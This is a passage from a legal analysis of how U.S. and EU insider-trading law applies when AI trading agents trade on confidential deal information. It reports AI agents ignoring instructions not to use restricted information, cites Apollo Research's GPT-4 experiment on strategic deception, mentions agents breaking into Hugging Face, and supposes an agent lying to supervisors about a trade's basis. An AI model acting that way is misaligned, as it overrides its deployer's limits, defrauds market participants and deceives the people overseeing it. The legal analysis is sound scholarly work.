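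Case 3 probably fails both tests. No person was aware of the bid through the model, and the SEC would struggle to show that the training documents influenced the trade. But if a portfolio manager had separately read the memo, the SEC could satisfy the awareness test without any evidence about the model.

The customer in Case 4 was unaware of the information, but a jury could infer awareness from the timing, as with Panuwat's email. *Adler* also concerned later trades, in 1992. Pegram phoned a Comptronix director who knew about an accounting fraud, and the call lasted 72 seconds. Fourteen minutes after it began, Pegram's wife told their broker to sell 50,000 shares. The court held that a jury could infer from this sequence that Pegram had received a tip, although he had innocent explanations for the calls.

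### Plans made before the information arrived

If a court does find that the deployer was aware, the deployer can turn to the defenses in Rule 10b5-1(c). One protects trades that a person arranged before learning the information. The person must already have signed a binding contract to trade, instructed another person to trade, or adopted a written plan. That arrangement must then meet one of three conditions:

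1. It specifies the amount, price and date of the trade.
2. It includes "a written formula or algorithm, or computer program" that determines them.
3. It gives the person no further influence over the trades, and anyone else who does influence them is unaware of the information.

The trade must follow the arrangement, and the person must have acted in good faith. Since the 2022 amendments, most people must also wait 30 days before the first trade. Directors and officers trading their own company's shares must wait at least 90 days.

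A conventional program can meet these conditions. Suppose a firm adopts a written plan on June 1 to buy 10,000 shares on July 15 if the price is $40 or less, and simple software places the order. If the memo reaches the firm on July 5, the purchase can still go ahead. An AI agent could have written the plan, provided it cannot change the plan afterwards. But a firm can rely on a plan for a single purchase only once in 12 months, so such plans don't suit an agent that trades every day.

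The defense is harder to apply to an agent with open-ended instructions. The firm in Case 2 could argue that the agent is a "computer program", which the firm adopted before the memo arrived and never changed. The rule's wording arguably allows this, but it would be strange to protect the firm even when the agent traded because of inside information. The SEC explained in 2000 that the defense is for people who can show that the information "was not a factor in the trading decision". The firm cannot show that if the agent took the memo as an input and bought because of it.

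An agent that revises its strategy has a more basic problem, because under the rule any change to the amount, price or timing ends the existing plan and creates a new one with a new waiting period. The rule makes no exception for changes made by software. If the agent revises the June 1 plan on June 20, the earliest trading date moves from July 1 to July 20. An agent that revised its plan every week could never trade under the defense.

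The firm might reply that the agent is not changing the plan, only using discretion that the plan gave it. The third condition has a gap here, because it requires any other "person" with influence over the trades to be unaware of the information, and an AI agent is not a person. Under a literal reading, a firm could give all its discretion to an agent that reads deal memos and still qualify. A court would probably not allow this, because the SEC described this option as delegation to someone who does not know the information, and because the good-faith requirement would still apply.

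The customer in Case 4 may have given the agent a standing instruction, like those planned for Robinhood's Loops, to look for opportunities. That instruction would not qualify either, because it sets no amount, price or date, and the customer can change it at any time.

### The defense for firms when no individual decides

Rule 10b5-1(c)(2) provides another defense, but only for companies and other entities, so the customer in Case 4 cannot use it. The firm must prove that "the individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the information and that the firm had reasonable policies to keep such individuals from trading illegally. A typical user is a bank whose merger advisers know about a bid but whose traders, behind an internal barrier, do not.

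The firm in Case 2 might claim that it meets the awareness condition automatically, because no individual made the decision to trade and so no such individual knew about the memo. The SEC could answer that the firm has to prove that the individual who decided was unaware of the memo, which it cannot do if no individual decided. Under that reading, a firm would lose the defense by replacing its traders with software, even if its barriers were just as good. A court could avoid both results by treating the person who set the agent's task and supervised it as the individual who decided. This seems the most workable reading, since it keeps the defense available but still makes the firm prove that its policies were reasonable.

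The outcome in Case 2 would then depend on those policies. The firm told its agent not to use confidential information, but left a deal memo on a drive the agent could search. Michael and colleagues warn that instructions may not be enough, and suggest separating data by deal and limiting which models can reach it. The rule takes account of "the nature of the person's business", so a court could reasonably expect a firm that trades through agents to build barriers that stop agents as well as employees.

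Michael and colleagues also recommend audit trails, which could help a firm show that a trade was not based on restricted information. They acknowledge that these records may be less useful where knowing possession is enough for liability. A barrier that keeps the memo from the agent helps under either test.

In Case 1 the defense fails if the court treats the employee who supplied the memo as the person who made the investment decision. The firm could argue instead that an unaware supervisor made the decision, but it would then have to explain why its policies let an employee feed deal documents to a trading agent. In Case 3 the court would have to look at how the firm checked its training data.

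### AI analysis as a cover story

In the four cases, software trades, or may have traded, on inside information. Axelrod and Engelmyer describe the reverse, in which a person has the information and the software supplies an innocent reason for the trade. Someone receives a tip about a company, asks an AI system to analyze its shares, gets a detailed case for buying, and buys. If investigators ask, the trader points to the analysis.

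Using research as cover for a tipped trade is older than AI. In *Teicher*, Frankel bought options on American Brands after a tip and only then asked a colleague to research the company. Once the SEC began asking questions, he rehearsed four reasons for the purchase with that colleague, including the research. The jury convicted him of perjury and obstruction of justice as well as fraud. AI makes the tactic easier because a convincing report now takes minutes and needs no colleague who might later testify.

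Like any lawful research, the AI's report helps a trader who has inside information only if a court applies the use test. It could matter most in a criminal case, where Axelrod and Engelmyer think it might create reasonable doubt. They add that a trader with small pieces of nonpublic information could present the AI's work as a mosaic, though several prominent defendants, including the hedge-fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, have tried the mosaic defense and lost.

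Even under the use test, the trader has to explain why they asked the AI about that company. If the tip prompted the question, it helped cause the trade, however sound the AI's analysis was. If the AI recommended twelve companies and the trader bought only the one they had a tip about, the recommendation does not explain why they chose that one. A trader who claims to have relied on the AI is more believable if they were researching the company before the tip or regularly buy what the AI recommends.

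A more careful trader might keep the tip out of the conversation and tell a trading agent to study the company and buy if the shares look cheap. The agent would then decide without any inside information, but the trader would have used the tip to choose which company it studied.

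## Intent when no person chose the trade

Trading on inside information is fraud under Section 10(b) only if the defendant had scienter. The employee in Case 1 plainly did. In Cases 2 and 3, no person knew that inside information might be influencing the purchase, so some lawyers think nobody may be liable for fraud.

### What counts as scienter

The standard definition of scienter, "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud", comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Leston Nay, the president of a Chicago brokerage, persuaded customers to put money into escrow accounts that did not exist. Nobody else at the brokerage could open mail addressed to him, even when he was away. After the fraud came to light in 1968, the customers sued the brokerage's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule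 and led investigators to the fraud. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence", not dishonesty. The Court held that negligence is not enough, and the customers lost.

That was a private suit for damages. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Section 10(b) requires scienter regardless of who sues or what remedy they seek, so the SEC has to prove it too.

*Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness can count as scienter. *Supreme Court Talks About Recklessness Being Tantamount to Scienter* (Hamilton, 2007) reports that the Court still had not decided the question three decades later. The Court did observe that every federal appeals court to consider the matter had accepted recklessness, though they disagreed about the degree required. A common definition, which *Can AI Act With Scienter?* applies to companies that draft disclosures with AI, puts recklessness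 closer to knowledge than to serious carelessness. It requires "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading buyers or sellers, and the danger must be either known to the defendant or "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it".

Courts also treat willful blindness as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. The customer in Case 4 would meet that test if they expected emails about a bid and left them unopened so that the agent could trade while they stayed ignorant.

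In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove the violation was willful. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, cite a Fifth Circuit decision that distinguishes "knowingly", which requires knowledge of the facts, from "willfully", which requires knowledge that the conduct broke the law. Some courts require less in securities cases. In *United States v. Tarallo* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that the defendant must know the act is wrongful but need not know it is illegal.

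### The argument that nobody is liable

The argument runs as follows:

1. Securities fraud requires scienter.
2. Only a person can have scienter.
3. In Cases 2 and 3, no person had it.
4. Therefore nobody committed securities fraud.

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, bases this kind of conclusion on the unpredictability of neural networks. Bathaee imagines a trading system whose designer gives it market data and a Twitter account and tells it only to maximize profit. The system starts making money. It rapidly places and withdraws orders and retweets news articles, often before and after it trades, and the designer cannot tell why. Then the price of a stock it often trades collapses, the system profits, and investors sue for fraud. The designer replies that the goal was lawful and that the retweets came as a surprise.

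Bathaee thinks this defense would almost always work. A court can look for the designer's purpose in a conventional program's instructions, but a neural network contains no instruction to deceive anyone. The designer was probably negligent in failing to prohibit the conduct, but negligence does not amount to fraud.

This example concerns market manipulation, for which courts often require proof that the defendant meant to affect prices. Insider trading does not require that aim. A deployer who knew that an agent was buying shares because of a stolen memo could have scienter without understanding the rest of its strategy. The model's opacity therefore protects the deployer less than it protects Bathaee's designer, and it matters less than whether anyone knew about the memo.

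Peterson and Nolette, lawyers at Wiley Rein, make the argument for criminal law. In their example, a trading startup uses an agent when its human traders are unavailable and programs it not to violate securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent's material includes a version of the federal code from before 2010, when Congress explicitly banned spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders to move the price, intending to cancel them before anyone can fill them. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a lot of it.

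According to Peterson and Nolette, no human in this example acted knowingly or willfully, and the worst anyone did was fail to notice the error. Due process generally prevents courts from imprisoning people who are not personally to blame. Convicting the company is also difficult, because corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Peterson and Nolette expect enforcement agencies to turn to civil law, where negligence is sometimes enough. Civil law is less useful against insider trading because, under *Aaron*, the SEC must prove scienter even in civil cases under Section 10(b).

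Hall, the Davis Polk lawyer, describes a broader problem in "The vanishing defendant", an article outlined in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026). Securities law, Hall writes, depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why", but an AI agent can plan and act for long periods without a human directing each step. Hall does not claim that every such defendant would win. In a later article in the series, also outlined by Davis Polk, Hall urges Congress to act promptly and predicts that courts will ask less about who acted and more about who put the system into the market.

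The scienter requirement is the firmest part of the argument, but it does not apply to every antifraud provision. In *Aaron*, the Court also held that parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which prohibits fraud in the offer or sale of securities, do not require scienter. This makes little difference in the four cases, because any deception happens when the agent buys. But if an agent sold shares ahead of bad news, the SEC could argue that negligence was enough. An agent's deployer would then be safer when the secret is good news, which is hard to justify except by the different wording of the two statutes.

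### What the people around the model knew

The claim that no person had scienter is easier to challenge, because people made decisions before the agent traded. Michael and colleagues point out that the SEC need not show the model had a guilty mind. It could ask how the firm reviewed its data sources, whether anyone knew they contained inside information, who set and monitored the restrictions, and whether a human checked the model's output. The relevant people include those who load the data, develop the model, approve it for compliance, manage the portfolio and monitor the trading.

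This approach gives the SEC many people to question, but none of them necessarily had scienter. A person can know that a model has access to inside information, and so know of the risk, without knowing about any trade. The closest precedent may be *SEC v. Obus*, in which the Second Circuit said that a tipper must act deliberately or recklessly and that negligence is not enough. If giving an agent access to a drive resembles giving a tip, liability depends on how much the person knew about the drive and the agent.

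The table shows how much this matters by making small changes to Case 2. No court has applied these categories to an AI agent, so the last two columns are predictions.

| What someone at the firm knew | Probable state of mind | Enough for a civil case? | Enough for a criminal case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew that the drive held deal documents, and nobody checked | Negligence | No | No |
| An employee knew that it held them and connected the agent anyway, relying on the instruction not to use them | Possibly recklessness | Perhaps | Doubtful |
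| An employee strongly suspected that it held them and told colleagues not to look | Willful blindness, if the employee also expected the agent to use them | Probably | Perhaps |
| An employee knew that the memo was there and expected the agent to use it | Knowledge | Yes | Yes, with strong evidence |

The argument that nobody is liable therefore works for only some versions of Case 2. In practice, firms will rarely be completely ignorant, because somebody has to choose which folders an agent can search.

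In Case 3, the intent that matters is that of the people who chose the training data. They would have had to know that the data included deal documents and expect the model to retain something from one of them and trade on it while the bid was still secret. That danger is much less obvious than the one in Case 2, where the agent could open the file.

### Coscia and Quoine

Courts have already dealt with trades that a computer placed, and have usually looked for intent or knowledge in the person behind the program.

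*United States v. Coscia* was the first criminal conviction for spoofing by high-frequency trading. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned programs that placed large orders and quickly canceled them. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for programs that acted "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market. The programs canceled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when another trader filled part of one or Coscia's small orders had gone through. Bathaee adds that Coscia's order-to-fill ratio, which compares the size of the orders a trader shows the market with the size of the trades completed, was 1,600%, compared with 91% for other traders. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017. Although software placed the orders, it was carrying out a plan that Coscia had described to Park.

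*Quoine v. B2C2*, a contract dispute in Singapore, concerned knowledge rather than intent to defraud. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left very few orders on the market. B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual price. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other defenses, that the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it, but no human at B2C2 had been watching when the trades went through.

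In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote its trading program until the trades took place. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether, for the program to use when it lacked enough market data. The majority found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake by other traders, and B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realized at once that something had gone wrong.

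Both cases were easier than Case 2 because a person had chosen the rule the program followed. Coscia specified when to cancel the orders, and B2C2's programmer picked the number 10. The Singapore courts stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same input in the same way. The trial judge expected the law to develop differently for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

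The only rule anyone at the firm in Case 2 wrote about takeover memos was the instruction not to use them. The engineers who trained the underlying model may have finished before the bid existed, in which case they could not have known about it. The best equivalent of Park's testimony would be the instructions employees gave the agent and the messages in which employees discussed those instructions. The instructions in Case 2 help the firm. If employees had told the agent to check the deals folder before choosing shares, the case would look much more like *Coscia*. Mance's approach might suit an agent better because it is based on what a trader would have known, not on what a programmer foresaw. But in a fraud case the government has to prove what the defendant actually knew.

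*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that human intention lies behind everything an AI system does, even when the system devises its own strategy. Somebody always specifies what the system should optimize, and other people select its training data, decide where to deploy it, write its prompts and choose whether to correct it afterwards. Hilbert would trace these choices and divide responsibility by how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

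Hilbert accepts that people rarely intend the harmful output itself. Their lack of intent may not matter in a suit over negligence or a defective product, but it matters a great deal in a fraud case. Although the firm in Case 2 certainly intended to make a profit, it did not necessarily intend to deceive the bidder. Hilbert's approach would help the SEC identify whom to question, but the SEC would still need evidence that one of those people had scienter.

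### When deploying an agent is reckless

If nobody knew that the agent had found the memo, the SEC's best argument may be that deploying the agent was itself reckless. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech he gave as SEC chair, Gensler (2024) used three categories of harm from an article by Robin Feldman and Kara Stein. Programmable harm, where someone optimizes an algorithm to defraud the public, is simply fraud. For predictable harm, Gensler asked whether the deployer had recklessly or knowingly disregarded foreseeable risks. He left truly unpredictable harm largely to the courts, but thought that most opportunities for deception at the time were programmable or predictable.

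According to Law360's *SEC's Gensler Promises 'War' On AI Fraud*, Gensler warned companies that it could be "reckless" not to test technology before using it. His speech gave his own views and did not bind the SEC. He also moved quickly from whether a deployer had been reckless to whether it had acted reasonably, which is the test for negligence. A firm's poor testing of its agent is not necessarily an extreme departure from ordinary care, especially while the industry is still working out what ordinary care requires.

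There also has to be a danger of deception, not just of losing money or breaking a company rule, so letting an agent trade is not reckless in itself. It might be reckless if the deployer knew that the agent could read confidential deal documents and trade the shares of the companies involved, and relied only on a written instruction to keep it from doing both.

Published tests are relevant to whether that reliance was reckless. In his speech, Gensler cited the report on Apollo Research's GPT-4 experiment when he asked whether deployers' safeguards account for models that "may strategically deceive users". According to Michael and colleagues, the model reportedly ignored an instruction not to trade on certain information because it rated doing nothing as riskier. The firm in Case 2 relied on a similar instruction.

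The SEC could argue that a professional firm must have known by 2026 that agents sometimes fail to follow instructions, particularly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. The firm could reply that the experiment used an older model, that the researchers deliberately put it under pressure, and that knowing models can misbehave is different from knowing of a danger in this deployment. The firm seems to have the better argument if the SEC can point only to published research. Recklessness requires a danger that the defendant knew about or that was obvious, and the SEC cannot prove either with a paper that nobody at the firm had read.

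The SEC's case would be stronger if the evidence were closer to the firm's deployment. A compliance memo discussing the experiment would show that someone at the firm knew about the problem. A developer's published test of the model the firm used would be harder to dismiss as out of date. The most damaging evidence would be a pre-launch trial by the firm in which the agent found a planted memo and bought the shares.

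This gives firms a reason not to test their agents, because a firm that never tests learns nothing that the SEC can use against it. The doctrine of willful blindness only partly solves the problem, since it applies only if the firm already suspected what a test would show. Most retail customers, like the one in Case 4, will not have seen this research, and a court would be unlikely to call them reckless for using a feature that their broker advertised.

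### Whether a model can have intent of its own

Another response to the argument that nobody is liable is that things other than people can have intent. The law firm Jones Walker describes a white paper by Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay of Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics. They argue that machine autonomy stops being a puzzle once courts understand legal intent "functionally rather than metaphysically". Courts can't see into anyone's mind, so they infer intent from what people do. They also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

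Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a way to measure something similar. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** whether its behavior is organized around a stable goal.
- **Foresight:** whether it anticipates the consequences of what it does.
- **Volition:** whether it starts actions that nobody prompted.
- **Temporal commitment:** whether it sticks to a plan over time and after interruptions.
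- **Coherence:** whether its steps and explanations fit its goal.

The system's average score determines its level. Suppose the agent in Case 2 scored 4 for purpose, 2 for temporal commitment and 3 for everything else. Its average would be 3.0, which would put it at level 3, the second highest.

A court could not tell from that score whether the agent had meant to deceive the bidder. The test measures a general capacity for pursuing goals, whereas scienter concerns a particular deception. The same agent would score 3.0 if it had never found the memo and had picked the shares from public filings. Chiappetta and Mahari designed the test mainly to decide how much oversight a system needs. They acknowledge that nobody has validated it, that human scorers might disagree, and that systems might behave differently during testing.

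A court interested in functional intent would learn more from the agent's conduct around the trade. Judges already let juries treat a cover-up as a sign of guilt. A person who retrieved a memo marked confidential, bought the shares and then gave supervisors a false reason would have trouble denying scienter. But an agent that did the same may have lied because its model learned from human writing, where lies are common in stories about insider trading, and it is unclear whether such a lie reflects any intention. The lie would also have deceived the supervisors, while the fraud in a misappropriation case is against the source of the information.

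The comparison with corporations is also weaker than it looks. When a court finds that a company intended something, it has normally attributed a human employee's intent to the company. With an AI agent there may be no such person. The agent cannot be a defendant, so a court would still need a reason to treat its intent as the deployer's. If the court did so automatically, a deployer who had taken every precaution could be liable for fraud, which is close to strict liability (liability without fault). *Hochfelder* and *Aaron* make that result difficult to reach without new legislation.

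So a court could use a functional account of intent to decide when an agent had behaved like a fraudster, but that finding could not by itself make the deployer a fraudster.

### Combining what different employees know

The knowledge needed for scienter may also be divided among a firm's employees. Suppose that in Case 2 a merger adviser knows that the memo is on the shared drive, an engineer knows that the agent can search the drive, and a portfolio manager knows that the agent buys shares without approval. None of them knows what the others know. The appeals courts disagree about whether a firm can have scienter when no single employee does, which is a question of corporate scienter.

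The strictest approach requires that one person had the guilty intent. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit held that courts should normally look at the state of mind of the official who made or approved a false statement, not at the combined knowledge of the company's employees.

Other courts are more flexible. Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees’ Knowledge to Corporation* quotes the Second Circuit, which said in *Dynex* (2008) that investors may be able to show a strong inference of scienter for a company without showing it for any specific individual. The Seventh and Ninth Circuits have taken similar positions. In *Omnicare* (2014), the Sixth Circuit rejected the existing approaches as flawed and adopted a middle course, which looks at the people who made, prepared or approved the statement, and at senior managers who knowingly or recklessly tolerated it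 afterwards.

Even the flexible courts do not just add up everything that employees know. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Gordon Discusses Second Circuit Decision on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud* (2020) describes *Jackson v. Abernathy*, in which the Second Circuit required "collective fraudulent conduct", not "mere mismanagement". Investors can show this through the person who made the statement or other officers involved in spreading it. They can also rely on a statement so "dramatic" that a court can infer that the company knew it was false. The Seventh Circuit gave the hypothetical example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none.

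All these decisions concern false statements, and the firm in Case 2 made no statement. A court might extend the idea to a purchase so large and so well timed that someone senior must have known the reason for it. But the purchase in Case 2 cost $400,000, which would probably attract no attention at a large fund.

Prosecutors face a similar problem. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew about a customer's cash withdrawals and the bank's duty to report them. The ruling concerned knowledge, not intent to deceive. Peterson and Nolette cite a later decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that tied corporate intent to specific employees.

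Even combined, the knowledge of the adviser, the engineer and the portfolio manager would show only that the firm had the facts it needed to see the danger. None of the three knew that the agent had read the memo, which was recorded only in the agent's logs. A court that accepted the broadest version of corporate scienter might therefore find the firm reckless, but it would have to count the information held by the software as the firm's own knowledge to find that the firm knew the trade's true basis.

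## The European Union's prohibition, which presumes use

European Union law makes it easier to hold a firm responsible for information that only its software has read. MAR, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), prohibits insider dealing because it gives a trader an unfair advantage over other investors. The prohibition applies even if no one broke a promise or told a lie. A regulator has to show that a person traded while possessing inside information, and the law then presumes that the person used it.

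### Articles 7, 8 and 9

Article 7 defines inside information about shares as precise information that has not been made public, relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities, and would probably have a significant effect on the price if it came out. Information is precise if it concerns something that has happened or may reasonably be expected to happen, and is specific enough to support a conclusion about its effect on the price. A single step towards a deal can qualify, and the memo about the planned bid clearly does.

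The words "directly or indirectly" could also help a regulator pursue shadow trading. The regulator would still have to show that news about one company related to another company's shares, but it would not need to argue about the wording of an employer's policy, as the SEC did in its case against Matthew Panuwat.

Under Article 8, insider dealing occurs when a person possesses inside information and uses it to buy or sell the securities it relates to. Using it to cancel or change an earlier order also counts. The article covers directors, shareholders, people with access to the information through their work, and people who have it through "criminal activities". Lawyers call them primary insiders. The article covers anyone else, known as a secondary insider, only if they know or ought to know that they have inside information.

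Several of the American defendants would have found it harder to escape liability under these rules. Vincent Chiarella learned of the takeovers through his job, so it would not have mattered that he had no relationship with the sellers. A court would not have to decide whether a hacker like the one in *Dorozhko* got in by deception or by exploiting a flaw in the server. The clients who sold after Raymond Dirks's tip could have been liable even though his informant gained nothing.

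Article 9 lists legitimate behavior. Article 9(1) protects a firm that possesses inside information if its internal arrangements effectively kept that information from the person who decided on the trade and anyone who influenced them. The firm must also not have encouraged the trade. This is the European counterpart of the entity defense in Rule 10b5-1. Other paragraphs protect market makers, brokers who carry out clients' orders, and people who fulfill an obligation they took on before they had the information. Under Article 9(6), a regulator can still find an infringement in any of these cases if it establishes an illegitimate reason for the trade.

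### Spector and the presumption of use

In 2003 Spector Photo Group, a listed Belgian company, was buying its own shares to cover stock options for its staff. It made four purchases of 2,000 shares each. In August one of its managers, Chris Van Raemdonck, placed two orders for another 19,773 at an average price of €9.97. Spector then published news about its results and commercial policy. By the end of the year the shares stood at €12.50, so the August purchases were worth about €50,000 more than Spector had paid. The Belgian regulator fined the company €80,000 and Van Raemdonck €20,000. Both objected that the regulator had not shown they bought because of the coming news.

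In *Spector Photo Group NV and Chris Van Raemdonck* (2009), the European Court of Justice ruled that a primary insider who has inside information and trades in the relevant securities is presumed to have used it, though the insider can rebut the presumption. A 1989 directive had prohibited insiders from taking advantage of information "with full knowledge of the facts", but the 2003 directive that applied to Spector left those words out. The court concluded that the newer definition of insider dealing was objective and did not require separate proof of intent.

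They also gave three reasons why it was fair to presume intent. Primary insiders have a special responsibility. A trade results from a series of decisions, so the trader can hardly have been unaware of what they were doing. Information a trader possesses will normally have played some part in the decision to trade.

This reasoning fits Case 2 poorly because software made the decisions that led to the purchase, and the people at the firm were unaware of them. A court could therefore refuse to apply the presumption. But the judges also said that the prohibition exists to put investors on an equal footing, and that it would be less effective if regulators had to examine the trader's state of mind every time. The first point applies here too, because a shareholder who sells at $40 misses the same $12 whether a person or a program read the memo.

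The presumption now appears in Recital 24 of MAR, which replaced the 2003 directive. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and they guide interpretation but are not rules. Kinander (2019), in *Ten Years After*, doubts that the presumption should cover secondary insiders, because the court relied partly on the fact that primary insiders deal with inside information every day. Recital 24 does not distinguish between primary and secondary insiders, but Kinander considers a recital a poor basis for extending the rule.

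The firm in Case 2 and the customer in Case 4 both had access to the information through their work, so they would be primary insiders if they possessed it. Kinander's doubt matters more for an agent that picks up a leaked memo in an online chat group unconnected to its deployer's job. In that case, the regulator would also have to show that the deployer knew or ought to have known that the memo contained inside information.

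### Forecasts built on public data

An agent's own forecast of a takeover could meet the definition of inside information in Article 7 of MAR, since it may be precise, unpublished and likely to move the price. In the United States, the forecaster is not liable because nobody owes a duty over the forecast. MAR requires no breach of duty, so the forecaster needs an exception. Under Recital 28, research and estimates based on publicly available data are not inside information "per se".

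Dörte Poelzig and Paul Dittrich, legal scholars at the University of Hamburg, interpret "publicly available" broadly to include any data that members of the public could lawfully obtain, even if nobody has published it and collecting it is expensive. They cite an example from the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, in which a train passenger sees a factory on fire and phones a broker to sell the owner's shares. An agent that studies satellite images of parking lots is in a similar position.

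Even a forecast based on public data may be inside information if the market routinely expects its publication and it helps to set prices, or if it comes from a recognized commentator. An agent at a well-known research firm could therefore break the rules by buying shares the day before the firm publishes a favorable report. Recital 28 also does not protect a forecast that draws on a confidential memo, so it is of little use to the firm in Case 3 unless the firm can show that training the model on the memo had no effect.

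### Whose trade it is

Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* that MAR already covers insider dealing by an autonomous agent. An agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it cannot break the rules itself. They attribute its trades to whoever uses it in their organization. Article 9(1) assumes that an employee's trades for a firm normally count as the firm's, and they see no reason for a different result when an agent replaces the employee.

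This part of their argument is the strongest because Article 8 covers anyone who acquires shares "directly or indirectly" for their own account, as the firm in Case 2 and the customer in Case 4 did.

The further claim that attribution is a matter for EU law alone is less certain. Its aim is to have the same rule everywhere in the EU, but under Recital 40 courts should recognize different national mechanisms for making companies and their decision-makers liable. Article 8(5) also extends the prohibition, "in accordance with national law", to people who took part in a company's decision. Courts in two countries might therefore disagree about which employees, if any, are liable along with the firm.

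### When information counts as possessed

Poelzig and Dittrich conclude that Article 8(1) does not require any human to know the information, although lawyers have usually equated possessing information with knowing it. They point out that the article uses the word "possesses", while the rule for secondary insiders adds "knows or ought to know". If the agent's trade is attributed to the deployer, the information used in the trade should be too.

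They do not think availability alone is enough, because information can become part of a decision only once the agent takes it in. In Case 2, the firm would possess the memo from when the agent read it, not from when someone saved it to the drive.

"Knows or ought to know" refers to whether a person recognized something as inside information, not whether they had read it. Someone can know about a bid without realizing that it is secret. The difference in wording therefore suggests that primary insiders need not recognize that information is secret, but it does not suggest that they can possess a document they have never seen. The purpose of the rule is a better argument that they can, since a firm could otherwise avoid the prohibition by letting software do all its reading.

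Under their test, the customer in Case 4 possesses the information once the agent reads the email. If the customer had bought the shares personally, without opening the email, the information would have been merely available. This difference is odd but defensible, because the email could have influenced the purchase only if the agent had read it.

A regulator may not need this argument against a firm. Article 9(1) implies that a firm can possess information that its traders lack. In Case 3, if the firm's merger advisers had read the memo, the firm arguably possessed it, regardless of what the model had retained. The presumption of use would then apply to the purchase. In Europe, the firm would have to prove that the training documents did not influence the trade, or rely on Article 9(1), whereas an American regulator would have to prove that they did.

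### Rebutting the presumption

Poelzig and Dittrich think that deployers will hardly ever be able to rebut the presumption, because they cannot reconstruct how an opaque model reached its decision. They worry that this would effectively stop firms from using powerful AI with large datasets.

That seems too pessimistic for Case 2. If the logs showed that the agent had placed its order before it read the memo and did not change it afterward, Recital 25 would protect the purchase. If the agent had raised its price limit after reading the memo, the presumption would apply to that change. The firm could also offer evidence from re-running the agent without the memo. That is much harder in Case 3, so Poelzig and Dittrich's concern is more realistic there.

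If a defendant has no way to rebut the presumption, the presumption may be unlawful. The European Court of Justice accepted it in *Spector* on the condition that defendants could rebut it, and noted that human-rights law requires such presumptions to stay within reasonable limits. That the presumption may be unlawful is a stronger reason than the risk of discouraging AI to give deployers another defense.

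### A "compliance by design" defense

Poelzig and Dittrich find a defense in Article 9(1), although its wording does not suit agents. It refers to "the natural person who made the decision", and there may be no such person. They would still extend it to agents because of its purpose. A firm does not directly control each decision of its traders, yet it can avoid liability for their insider dealing if it took proper precautions. They argue that a firm should also be able to avoid liability for an agent's trades if it took proper precautions designed for agents, which they call a "compliance by design" defense.

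They would also extend it to individuals by analogy. In their view, lawmakers left individuals out by accident, because in 2014 they were thinking of programs that followed fixed rules. An individual who delegates trading to an agent is in much the same position as a firm that delegates it to an employee. Courts must normally be careful about stretching laws that carry penalties, but this analogy would help the defendant.

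But when Recital 30 excuses a company that took "all reasonable measures", the employee who committed the abuse can still be punished, whereas if a court excuses an agent's deployer, there may be nobody left to punish. The analogy for individuals has a further weakness, because Article 9(1) exists partly to let one department of a firm trade while another holds a secret, and an individual has no departments. Still, it would be hard to justify punishing a careful individual for an accident for which a careful firm could be excused.

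The text creates two more problems for the defense. Article 9(1) requires arrangements that "effectively ensure" that the information does not reach the decision-maker, and if the agent has read the memo, that is evidence that the arrangements failed. The defense therefore depends on courts preferring the looser standard in Recital 30. Article 9(6) could also remove the defense, since buying because of a secret memo looks like an illegitimate reason. For the defense to survive, a court would have to hold that the deployer's reason matters, not the agent's.

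### What precautions would be enough

Poelzig and Dittrich would require technical measures to keep inside information out of the agent's input. These measures would have to be reasonable given the state of the art, the risk and likely extent of insider dealing, and the cost. They also suggest internal policies on AI use, restricted access to sensitive files, and staff training. In a summary of their paper, they add strict data governance and continuous monitoring.

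The firm in Case 2 would probably fail this test. It relied on an instruction, and Apollo Research's GPT-4 experiment, which Poelzig and Dittrich also discuss, had already shown that a model may ignore instructions. A firm would have a much better defense if it had stored deal files where the agent could not reach them, blocked purchases of the involved companies' securities, and tested the agent with a planted memo. It might then be excused even if one mislabeled copy reached the agent.

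In Case 3 the firm itself put the deal documents into the training data, so it would struggle to show that it had designed the system to exclude them. The customer in Case 4 could have prevented the problem simply by not connecting a work mailbox to a trading agent, so the defense would probably fail there even if a court extended it to individuals.

### Why penalties may still require fault

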